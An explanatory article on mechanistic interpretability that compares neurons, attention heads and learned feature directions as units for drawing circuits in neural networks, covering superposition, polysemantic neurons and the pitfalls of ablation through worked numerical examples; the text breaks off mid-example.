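# Neurons, attention heads and feature directions as the units of neural network circuits

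## What is a circuit, and what units can it be drawn in?

A circuit is a small graph of a neural network's internal parts that accounts for one thing the network does. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs by examining their internal parts. Most of this work now concerns transformers, the architecture used in current language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a score, called a logit, to each possible next token.

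In subject-verb agreement, for example, a model should score "have" above "has" after "The secretaries near the car", even though the nearest noun, "car", is singular. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces this ability in Pythia-1b, a small open model, to a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons, in layers 1 to 12, act at the position of the subject and amplify the signal for singular or plural. The head, in layer 13, carries that signal to the position where the model predicts the verb. There the other eight neurons, in layers 14 and 15, use it to raise or lower the scores of the verb forms, though some of them reduce the correct form's advantage. The circuit covers only one route, since a second attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number.

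Drawing this graph required first choosing neurons and heads as its parts. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) calls an analysis "doomed" if it starts from wrong assumptions about the basic units. For example, if a network stores information in combinations of neurons, inspecting neurons one at a time will explain little. Researchers have drawn circuits using whole layers, attention heads, neurons and directions that span multiple neurons, and they still disagree about which to use.

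### The parts of a transformer

At each token position a transformer maintains a running vector, the residual stream: a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. It starts as a vector that stands for the token itself. Each layer then adds to it twice, first from an attention block and then from an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"). Leaving out some rescaling, the update is

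$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself; layers "read" from it by multiplying it by their weights and "write" to it by adding their outputs. Because layers only add to the stream, a part in layer 3 can affect a part in layer 20 without the layers between having to pass anything on.

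An attention head is the part of the network that moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. It does this through two separable operations. One compares the current position with itself and each earlier position to produce weights that sum to one, which determine how much the head takes from each position. The other transforms the vectors at those positions, which determines what information the head moves, and adds their weighted sum to the stream at the current position. The vector a head carries often has 64 or 128 numbers, so a single head can move several pieces of information at once.

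MLP blocks work on each position separately. Each consists of a large number of hidden units, the neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe a neuron by three quantities: a vector of weights $k_j$ with which it reads the stream, a single number $s_j$ that is its activation, and a vector $v_j$ that it writes. In the simplest design

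$$s_j = \sigma(k_j \cdot x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j s_j v_j,$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training fixes $k_j$ and $v_j$. Only the activation changes from one input to the next, so a neuron always writes the same vector, in a larger or smaller amount. In the strict sense, then, "neuron" means one hidden unit, and its activation is the value after the nonlinearity and before the output projection, the matrix that holds all the vectors $v_j$.

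Current models mostly use a more complicated neuron. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely adopted version is SwiGLU, which Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral share. A gated neuron of this kind reads the stream twice, with a gate vector and with a second vector that belongs to the "up-projection", and multiplies the results:

$$s = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{up}} \cdot x).$$

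Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Suppose the gate reading is 3, which Swish turns into about 2.86. If the up-projection reading is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and if it is −2, the activation is about −5.7. The neuron adds its output vector to the stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second. A ReLU neuron can't subtract its output vector, because its activation is never negative.

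Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out two further complications. Swish is slightly negative for weakly negative inputs, so a nearly shut gate can reverse the sign of the activation. Also, flipping the signs of both the up-projection vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so a positive activation can't be interpreted without knowing the output vector it multiplies. A gated neuron may need two labels, one for each sign of its activation.

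### Directions, and why the neuron axes are special

The activations at one place in a network form a vector with one entry per activation. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as "the subject is plural", and its feature direction is the vector along which the network writes or reads it. To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activations and the feature direction, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. If the activations are (2, 1, −1) and the feature direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the reading is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. Adding 1.5 times the direction to the activations raises the reading by 1.5, to 3.5, because this direction has length one.

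Within an MLP's hidden layer, a neuron is the direction along one axis, and a general direction is a weighted sum of many neurons' activations. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) stress that researchers can test a model's finite set of neurons one by one, but not its infinitely many directions. The weights that define a useful direction are also not among the model's parameters, so researchers have to find them, usually by training something else on top of the model.

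Whether there is reason to single out the coordinate axes depends on the part of the network. Elhage and colleagues say that a part has a *privileged basis* if some aspect of the architecture encourages features to line up with the axes. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its individual coordinates are arbitrary. If every vector in the stream is rotated, and all the weights that read from it or write to it are rotated in the same way, each coordinate holds a different number, but every dot product stays the same and the model behaves identically.

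Rotating the hidden layer of an MLP changes what the network computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose two hidden units have inputs (1, −1). Applying ReLU gives (1, 0), and rotating that result by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) makes the same point for SwiGLU blocks. Their hidden units can't be rotated freely, but they can be shuffled if the weights move with them, which renames the neurons without mixing them.

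An MLP's basis is privileged only before the output projection. The MLP's output is the sum of the vectors its neurons write to the residual stream, and its coordinates are as arbitrary as the stream's. Some papers use "neuron" for both the MLP's hidden units and these output coordinates. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) defines a neuron as any axis-aligned direction in the model's activations, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it, and Mueller and colleagues use the word as broadly. A claim that "neurons" make poor units can therefore be about either hidden units or arbitrary coordinates.

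A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but does not guarantee it. Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A leading explanation, they write, is superposition, in which a network represents more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions.

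### From parts to a circuit

For any choice of unit, a model can be drawn as a graph in which the nodes are units and each edge represents the influence of one node on another. A circuit is a small subset of these nodes and edges. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the same unit at two token positions as two nodes, since a neuron may matter at the subject but not at the verb.

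Researchers test whether a node matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with something uninformative and running the rest of the model as usual. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Zero ablation is simpler, but the unit may rarely take that value, in which case the damage may come from giving later layers an unusual input. Mean ablation over sentences that test subject-verb agreement, for example, keeps what those sentences have in common and removes what distinguishes a singular subject from a plural one.

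Ablating units one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each, which is slow when there are hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution replaces these runs with an estimate. Let $m$ be the quantity of interest, for instance the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, and let $a$ be a unit's activation on the original sentence and $a'$ its activation on a sentence with the other number. The estimated effect of swapping one for the other is

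$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

the change in the activation times the gradient, which is the rate at which $m$ responds to small changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model yield this number for every unit at once. The estimate assumes that the response is a straight line. Where it bends, Marks and colleagues average the gradient over ten points between the two activations, a version of the method known as integrated gradients.

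The choice of attribution method affects which components appear important. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, scored the heads and MLP blocks of five models with two attribution methods and found only a weak correlation between the scores, 0.36 on average. Attribution scores are best used to select candidate components, which ablation then has to confirm.

Two measures do the confirming for a circuit as a whole. Write $m(M)$ for the average of $m$ in the full model $M$, $m(\varnothing)$ for its average when every node is ablated, $m(C)$ for its average when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated, and $m(\overline{C})$ for its average when the circuit itself is ablated. Then

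$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose a model favours the correct verb form by 4.0 logits when intact and by 0.5 when every node is ablated. It favours the correct form by 3.3 logits when only the circuit is intact, and by 1.2 when only the circuit is ablated. Faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, and completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.2. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower score means a more complete circuit.

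Neither measure can replace the other. If a model has two routes to the right verb and the circuit contains only one, the circuit may reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly while the model without it does nearly as well, in which case faithfulness and completeness are both close to 1. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out units that work against the correct answer, like the contrary neurons in Pythia-1b.

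### What a good unit would provide

These tools apply equally to heads, neurons and learned directions, so they allow a comparison between units. Five properties matter for it.

- A few units should be enough. The usual test is how many nodes a circuit needs to reach a given faithfulness. Raw counts mislead across very different units, because one MLP block is a single node with thousands of neurons inside. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes are heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they are neurons.
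- A person should be able to describe each one: when it is active, and what it does to the output. Mueller and colleagues warn that written descriptions of neurons and features often cover cases where the unit is silent and miss cases where it is active.
- The same units should recur across examples of a task. Li and Subramani call this consistency. They extract a circuit for each of 1,000 examples, collect the units that appear in at least half of these circuits, and measure how much of a typical example's circuit that common set covers.
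- Units should be specific to the task. Li and Subramani compare the accuracy a model loses on addition, say, when they ablate the addition circuit with the average loss when they ablate the circuits of five other tasks. A gap near zero suggests that the circuit consists of machinery the model needs for everything.
- The units should belong to the model. Neurons and heads do. Feature directions often come from a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, that researchers train to imitate part of the first, and Arora and colleagues object that such a network is only an approximation, with errors that nobody can interpret.

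How much each property matters depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues think the model's own parts are often sufficient if the goal is only to locate a behaviour. To explain a behaviour whose mechanism nobody has guessed in advance, they recommend starting from finer units such as learned directions, even though these must be trained and may misrepresent the model.

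## Why did single neurons come to look like the wrong unit?

Between 2013 and 2023, researchers kept finding neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things, first in image classifiers and then in language models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) says that most interpretability tools now work with learned features or other directions in activation space, and few work with neurons. Researchers moved away from neurons because they observed that many are polysemantic and hypothesized that superposition was the cause. Neurons can be polysemantic even where superposition isn't the cause, and some of the best-known evidence for both claims is now in dispute.

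### Vision models, 2013 to 2020

Szegedy and colleagues (2013) raised an early doubt in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. They collected the images that most activated individual neurons in image classifiers and looked for what each neuron's images had in common. They did the same for random directions, meaning random weighted sums of the neurons in a layer, and found those sets of images just as coherent. If training had lined features up with neurons, the neurons' images should have been more coherent. The test was weak, though, because it relied on people looking at a handful of top images. Since similar images produce similar activations, the top images for almost any direction will have something in common.

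Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, were much more favourable to neurons. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 whose neurons are ReLU units that the network applies at every position in the image. After thousands of hours of work they concluded that the typical neuron is understandable. Their showpiece was a family of curve detectors in an early layer, each of which responds to curves in one orientation, and they gave seven kinds of evidence for it:

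- Images that an optimiser built to activate such a neuron contained curves.
- So did the photographs that activated it most.
- It responded to drawn curves near its own orientation, and only weakly if at all to straight lines and sharp corners.
- As they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually fell silent and the next one in the family took over.
- The weights from earlier curve detectors were themselves arranged along a curve.
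- Later neurons for circles and spirals used its output.
- Weights that the researchers set by hand reproduced much of its behaviour.

Other neurons could not be explained this way. The best known is 4e:55, in one of the later layers, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these had something in common and decided that they did not. They based this on feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

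Neurons with several meanings are a problem for circuits because the ambiguity multiplies. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible ones, and nobody can consider them separately.

*Zoom In* also proposed a cause, based on one circuit. A neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron, and the car signal goes to several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, because a later layer can use the overall pattern to distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. They were struck that the network already had a clean car neuron and then mixed its signal with others, so the mixing could not come from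 difficulty in telling cars from dogs.

### The same neurons re-examined in 2026

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, withdrew this reading in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's later essay, argues that no later neuron reads the car signal out of the supposed combination. Superposition is useful only if the network can recover the feature afterwards. Because cars and dogs rarely appear together, *Zoom In* had inferred that recovery was possible, but it did not trace a neuron that performs it.

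The Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that Cammarata's team traced gradients and ablated parts of the circuit, and concluded instead that the "dog" neurons detect left-right symmetrical objects that face the camera. Cars photographed from the front fit that description as well as dogs do, and the signal then passes to separate circuits for dogs and cars. The training set contains far more dogs than cars, so the optimiser used for the older visualisations tended to settle on dog pictures.

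If this is right, the field's original example of superposition in a trained network no longer counts as one. Cammarata adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the same structure. However, the claim that nothing reads the combination could be wrong, because the search may have missed something that does.

According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he also now thinks the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. 高 reports that pointed fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water activate it too, while round objects suppress it. In a ReLU network, this suppression is visible only before the nonlinearity. His team reached this interpretation by making the optimised images activate the network more like real photographs do, and by studying what suppresses the neuron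 as well as what excites it.

This contradicts the 2020 conclusion, and the evidence for curve detectors suggests how to settle the disagreement. If the neuron detects a V shape, plain drawings of a V should activate it, furry legs should activate it only when they form a V, and its incoming weights should add up to a V detector.

Cammarata makes a broader claim about the last layer of InceptionV1, where researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons. He retrained the network with architectural improvements adopted since 2014, keeping the model size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easily interpretable. This counts against superposition as the explanation for why the original neurons were hard to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had been the cause, the retrained neurons should have been hard to interpret too, because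 the network was no larger.

The original network was not necessarily clean. Cammarata says the old architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, though he thinks even its worst neurons spread to related concepts, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. "Easily interpretable" is also a judgement about single neurons, and a circuit built from them might still score poorly on faithfulness and completeness.

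He also tested the effect of a shortage of neurons directly. 高 describes an experiment in which he cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual connections, so information could not bypass it. The ten neurons covered broader categories rather than collecting unrelated features, and one took over the work of ten curve detectors. On its own this would be a mild test, since superposition helps only with rare features, and curves are common in photographs. But Cammarata reports the same pattern in whole networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network has a single car neuron where a large one has neurons for many kinds of car.

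Some findings point the other way. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the original network and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. This is weaker evidence against Cammarata than it may seem, because a sparse autoencoder could also split a good V detector into a part for cats and a part for cars. According to 高, Cammarata found that the autoencoder features respond several times more broadly than the neurons they came from.

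The essay's author presents it as a working hypothesis, and other researchers have been skeptical. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. His objection concerns how far the conclusions extend, so even a complete explanation of the 2014 image classifier would not answer it.

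### How superposition works

The theory of superposition does not depend on the car circuit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues worked it out for small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys what researchers have added since.

Take a layer with $m$ neurons that has to represent $d$ features, where $d$ is larger than $m$. Give each feature a value $f_i$, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a direction $w_i$ of length one. The activations of the layer are then

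$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i w_i .$$

To read feature $j$, a later layer takes the dot product with its direction:

$$w_j \cdot h = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i \,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

The first term is the value we want. The second is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $w_j$. If all the directions were perpendicular, there would be no interference, but a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions.

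The space of activations of $m$ neurons has room for far more than $m$ nearly perpendicular directions. For any small, fixed overlap we allow between directions, the number that fit grows exponentially with $m$. Even two random directions typically overlap by only about $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.04 for 512 neurons and 0.01 for 10,000.

Small overlaps still add up when many features are active together, which is why sparsity matters. Suppose that all overlaps have size 0.05 and random signs, and that every active feature has the value 1. With four other features active, the typical error in a reading is 0.05 × √4 = 0.1. With 400 others active, it is 0.05 × √400 = 1, as large as the signal itself. So a layer can hold a very large number of features with little error, provided that only a few of them are active on any one input.

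A nonlinearity can then remove most of the remaining interference. If the later layer subtracts 0.2 from each reading and applies ReLU, errors below 0.2 become zero. The subtraction also lowers the reading of a feature whose true value is 1 to about 0.8. When several overlapping features are active at once, their combined error can exceed 0.2, and some of it remains.

In the smallest case, two features share a single dimension in opposite directions, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$, where neither value is ever negative. As long as only one feature is active, ReLU$(h)$ recovers the first and ReLU$(-h)$ the second. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only one input in 10,000. This recovery fails without the nonlinearity, because when the features have equal variance, the best linear estimate of $f_1$ is $h/2$ plus a constant, which captures only half of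 the variance of $f_1$ however rare the features are.

The choice of decoder also affects how wide a layer must be. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to recover every combination of them. An elaborate search for the sparsest explanation of the activations can succeed with a width that grows only linearly, apart from a logarithmic factor. A network cannot run such a search in one layer, so an outside algorithm may recover features that the network itself cannot. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, gave this as one reason for looking for features with a fairly weak method, the sparse autoencoder.

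With more features than neurons, some neurons have to take part in several features. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) gives a construction in which neurons 4 and 10 both compute whether inputs $x_3$ and $x_6$ are true, using ReLU$(x_3 + x_6 - 1)$, which is 1 when both are true and 0 otherwise. If neuron 4 also serves a second pair of inputs, $x_2$ and $x_4$, together with neuron 7, it becomes active by mistake when $x_3$ and $x_2$ are true and the other two are not. Neurons 10 and 7 stay inactive, however, so a later layer that reads both neurons assigned to a pair gets only half the signal.

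Adler and colleagues trained small networks on logical formulas and found shared codes of this kind far more often than chance would produce. As the formulas grew, the networks could no longer fit all the codes, and their accuracy broke down. Gradient descent can therefore produce superposition by itself, at least in small networks on tasks made of many simple logical parts.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

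A neuron can respond to several features even when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. For example, suppose a layer has two gated neurons, whose activations can be negative, and represents two features with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron's activation rises with both features, while the second's rises with one and falls with the other. The two directions are perpendicular, so a dot product with each direction reads that feature without interference from the other, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis. No rotation could do this under superposition, because there would be more features than axes.

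For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder of a specified type must be able to read every feature to a specified accuracy. The presence of a polysemantic neuron is not enough to establish either condition.

Sometimes the features may simply be different from the ones the researcher has in mind. A network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

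$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right].$$

Some of its neurons will then respond to $x + y$ and others to $x - y$. A researcher who varies $x$ and $y$ one at a time will find that every neuron responds to both and may call them all polysemantic, although each does a single well-defined job. Cammarata's V-shape claim has the same form, with "cat" and "car" in place of $x$ and $y$.

Chance can also make features share a neuron, which Shi and colleagues call "incidental polysemanticity". A network's weights are random before training, so a neuron may happen to respond slightly to two unrelated features. If training strengthens each feature's strongest existing response, both features may end up on that neuron. Suppose 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of settling on the same neuron,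 so about five pairs should share a neuron even though there are ten neurons per feature.

Bricken and colleagues found that the training objective can favour polysemantic neurons as well. They imagine a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, which occur one at a time. The correct next token is different for each feature. Language models learn by minimising a loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct token.

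If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A perfectly but guesses among the other three tokens the rest of the time, for a loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Bricken and colleagues had tried to build models without superposition, even allowing only one active neuron at a time, but the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable.

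A neuron can appear polysemantic for different reasons, which call for different remedies. If the features are only misaligned with the neurons, a rotation is enough. If the researcher had the wrong concept, the neuron needs a better description. Superposition requires more directions than there are neurons, which is the assumption behind large learned dictionaries. Researchers can't determine which case applies by counting polysemantic neurons.

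### Language models in 2023

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) provided the most direct evidence for superposition in real language models. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations, and allowed each probe to use only $k$ neurons. A feature that a probe can predict from one neuron may have a neuron of its own, while a feature that requires several is spread across them. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

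The answer depended on the layer. In the early layers, many neurons responded to large collections of unrelated phrases, and the models represented particular phrases, such as "social security", through combinations of these neurons. Sharing neurons makes sense here because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, while an early layer has only thousands of neurons. The weights were also consistent with superposition. Toy models implement it with large weights and negative biases, where the biases act like the subtraction of 0.2 in the example above, and the first quarter of the layers showed this pattern much more strongly than the rest.

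In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single broad property, such as whether the text is Python code. On average, larger models used fewer neurons to represent a feature, but the effect of scale varied by feature. Some features gained a dedicated neuron, others split into finer features, and many showed no clear trend.

Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that a neuron that is active whenever a feature is present, but also at many other times, may be polysemantic or may represent something more general than the researchers were looking for. They also cautioned that a successful probe shows only that the information can be recovered from the neurons, not that later layers recover it. Cammarata found this gap in the car circuit. His re-examination of InceptionV1 doesn't overturn the "social security" result, because that result comes from different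 models and from phrases that are hard to group under one concept.

Two sets of scores from the same year did more to make single neurons look like the wrong unit. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their interpretability rubric, which Cammarata explains meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

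In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the job of describing neurons. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what activated each neuron in GPT-2, then used the description alone to predict the neuron's activations on other text. Only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons (about 1.7%) had descriptions that captured more than half of the variation in their activations.

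Both figures are poor guides to neurons in general. The 512 neurons of the one-layer model had to cover all the subjects and languages in a training set of 100 billion tokens, so unrelated features were exceptionally likely to share neurons. The OpenAI score depends on the neuron, the description and GPT-4's skill at prediction, and a low score could come from any of them. A neuron with one subtle function could score as badly as a neuron with five unrelated ones. Both scores measure only how well a person or a model can describe what activates a neuron, so neither is direct evidence about superposition. Cammarata now reports far higher figures for current language models, and those figures need their own evidence.

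There were other reasons to doubt that neurons were the right unit. Shone and Dunlap recall that the explanation of a neuron could change with the dataset researchers used to study it. Representations also seemed to change from one layer to the next, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Recalling facts seemed to involve many neurons at once.

Better descriptions of neurons would not remove one difficulty for studying circuits. Even if Cammarata is right that 4e:55 detects only V shapes, the network can still use it to recognise both cats and cars, and a researcher who ablates it to study one will disturb the other.

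## What goes wrong when a neuron shared by two computations is switched off?

Ablating a neuron removes its whole activation, regardless of which computations contributed to it. When two features share a neuron, the damage to one can depend on how strongly the other is present. An example with two features and three neurons shows this.

### A worked example

Let $A$ and $B$ be the values of two features, with the directions

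$$a = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1, 0), \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(0, 1, 1).$$

The activations of the three neurons are then

$$h = A\,a + B\,b = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(A,\; A + B,\; B).$$

Neuron 1 carries only $A$, neuron 3 carries only $B$, and neuron 2 carries their sum. The directions overlap, since $a \cdot b = 1/2$, so a plain dot product with $a$ gives $A + B/2$ instead of $A$. A later layer can avoid this interference by reading with the weights

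$$r_A = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(\tfrac43,\; \tfrac23,\; -\tfrac23\right),$$

for which $r_A \cdot h = A$ whatever the value of $B$. The negative weight on neuron 3 cancels the part of neuron 2's activation that comes from $B$. The same weights in reverse order, $r_B$, read $B$ exactly.

Now set neuron 2 to zero. The reading of $A$ becomes

$$\tfrac23 A - \tfrac13 B.$$

The table gives this reading for three inputs, along with the results of ablating each of the other neurons.

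| Reading of A | A = 3, B = 0 | A = 3, B = 3 | A = 0, B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 ablated | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 ablated | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 3 ablated | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Ablating neuron 2 lowers the reading by 1 when only $A$ is present and by 2 when both $A$ and $B$ are. When only $B$ is present, the reading drops from 0 to −1. So neuron 2 has no single "effect on $A$", and its average effect over a dataset depends on how often $B$ accompanies $A$. Neuron 3 carries no information about $A$, yet ablating it raises the reading from 3 to 4 when both features are present, because nothing cancels $B$ any more.

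Mean ablation has the same problem, though the numbers differ. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 3, equally often and independently. Fixing neuron 2 at its average then raises every reading in its row by 1, to 3, 2 and 0. A researcher who tests only inputs with $A$ alone would find no effect and conclude that neuron 2 plays no part in reading $A$.

Treating a set of neurons as a single unit, which Mueller and colleagues note is possible, doesn't help here either. If we ablate neurons 1 and 2 together, the two that carry $A$, the reading of $A$ becomes $-B/3$ instead of zero, and the reading of $B$ falls by a third.

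### Removing the feature instead of the neuron

Someone who knows the feature directions can remove $A$ alone by measuring it with $r_A$ and subtracting $A\,a$ from the activations. This leaves $B\,b$, so $r_A$ gives 0 and $r_B$ still gives $B$. The edit changes neurons 1 and 2, but it removes only the part of neuron 2's activation that came from $A$.

A common shortcut is to project out $a$, which removes everything along it: $h - (a \cdot h)\,a$. Suppose an input has $A = 0$ and $B = 3$. Because the directions overlap, $a \cdot h$ is 1.5, so the projection removes $1.5a$ even though $A$ is absent. If a later layer reads $B$ with a plain dot product with $b$, its reading falls from 3 to 2.25. A layer that uses $r_B$ still reads 3, but one that uses $r_A$ now reads −1.5 instead of 0. Whether the projection does harm therefore depends on the weights of later layers.

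Two features in three neurons meet the looser definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues use, which is based on overlap and readability, but not the usual one, which requires more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues therefore also count readable features per dimension. The ratio here is 2/3, and only a ratio above 1 shows that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

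When features outnumber neurons, even the clean edit can become impossible. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

If the features are never negative and only one is active at a time, a dot product followed by ReLU recovers each one exactly. But the three directions sum to zero, so $w_1 = -(w_2 + w_3)$. Any linear edit that leaves $w_2$ and $w_3$ unchanged also leaves $w_1$ unchanged, so no linear edit can erase only the first feature.

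Suppose the two dimensions are gated neurons, whose activations can be negative. Neuron 1 then points exactly along $w_1$ and looks dedicated to the first feature. But ablating it also lowers the reading of the second feature from 3 to 2.25 when that feature is active alone. When the second and third features are both 3, ablating it lowers both their readings from 1.5 to zero.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) states that under superposition, modifying one feature "inevitably perturbs others". That is true of a linear edit in this example. On inputs where a nonlinear decoder correctly works out which features are active, an edit that uses the decoder to subtract the right amount can disturb the others less. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* that superposition also prevents researchers from finding features one at a time by identifying a direction,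 removing it and searching what is left, because removing one feature's direction also removes part of the others.

### Neurons that share a computation

In these examples the neurons only store features for a later layer to read. Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks whose neurons share the work of computing something new. The task was to output the absolute value of every input. Each input was usually zero and otherwise lay anywhere between −1 and 1. The network had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and another ReLU at each output. Since

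$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x),$$

the obvious solution uses two neurons per input, one for each sign. A network with three inputs and six neurons learned exactly that.

The researchers then trained networks with 100 inputs, of steadily decreasing importance, and only 40 neurons. When inputs were often nonzero, each neuron served one input. When nonzero inputs were rare, neurons served several, and the networks computed approximate absolute values for more inputs than they could have if each input had its own neurons. At intermediate frequencies, the neurons for the most important inputs tended to serve only those inputs, while many others had a large weight for one input and smaller weights for a few more. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main input, so anyone who labels it from those activations will miss the other computations that an ablation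 would damage.

They also worked out how the sharing operates in one of these networks. One neuron reads two inputs with unequal weights and writes to the two outputs with the reciprocal weights:

$$n = \text{ReLU}\left(2x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2\right), \qquad \text{output 1 receives } \tfrac12 n, \qquad \text{output 2 receives } 2n.$$

This neuron handles positive values of $x_1$ and negative values of $x_2$. If $x_2 = -0.8$ and $x_1 = 0$, its activation is 0.4, and output 2 correctly receives 0.8. Output 1 should be zero but receives 0.2, a small error. If $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0$, the activation is 1.6, and output 1 correctly receives 0.8. But output 2, which should be zero, receives 3.2.

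A second neuron prevents this large error by strongly inhibiting output 2 whenever $x_1$ is positive. This makes the sum at output 2 negative, which the output ReLU turns into zero. To see what ablation does, suppose the inhibiting neuron computes ReLU$(x_1)$ and subtracts five times its activation from output 2.

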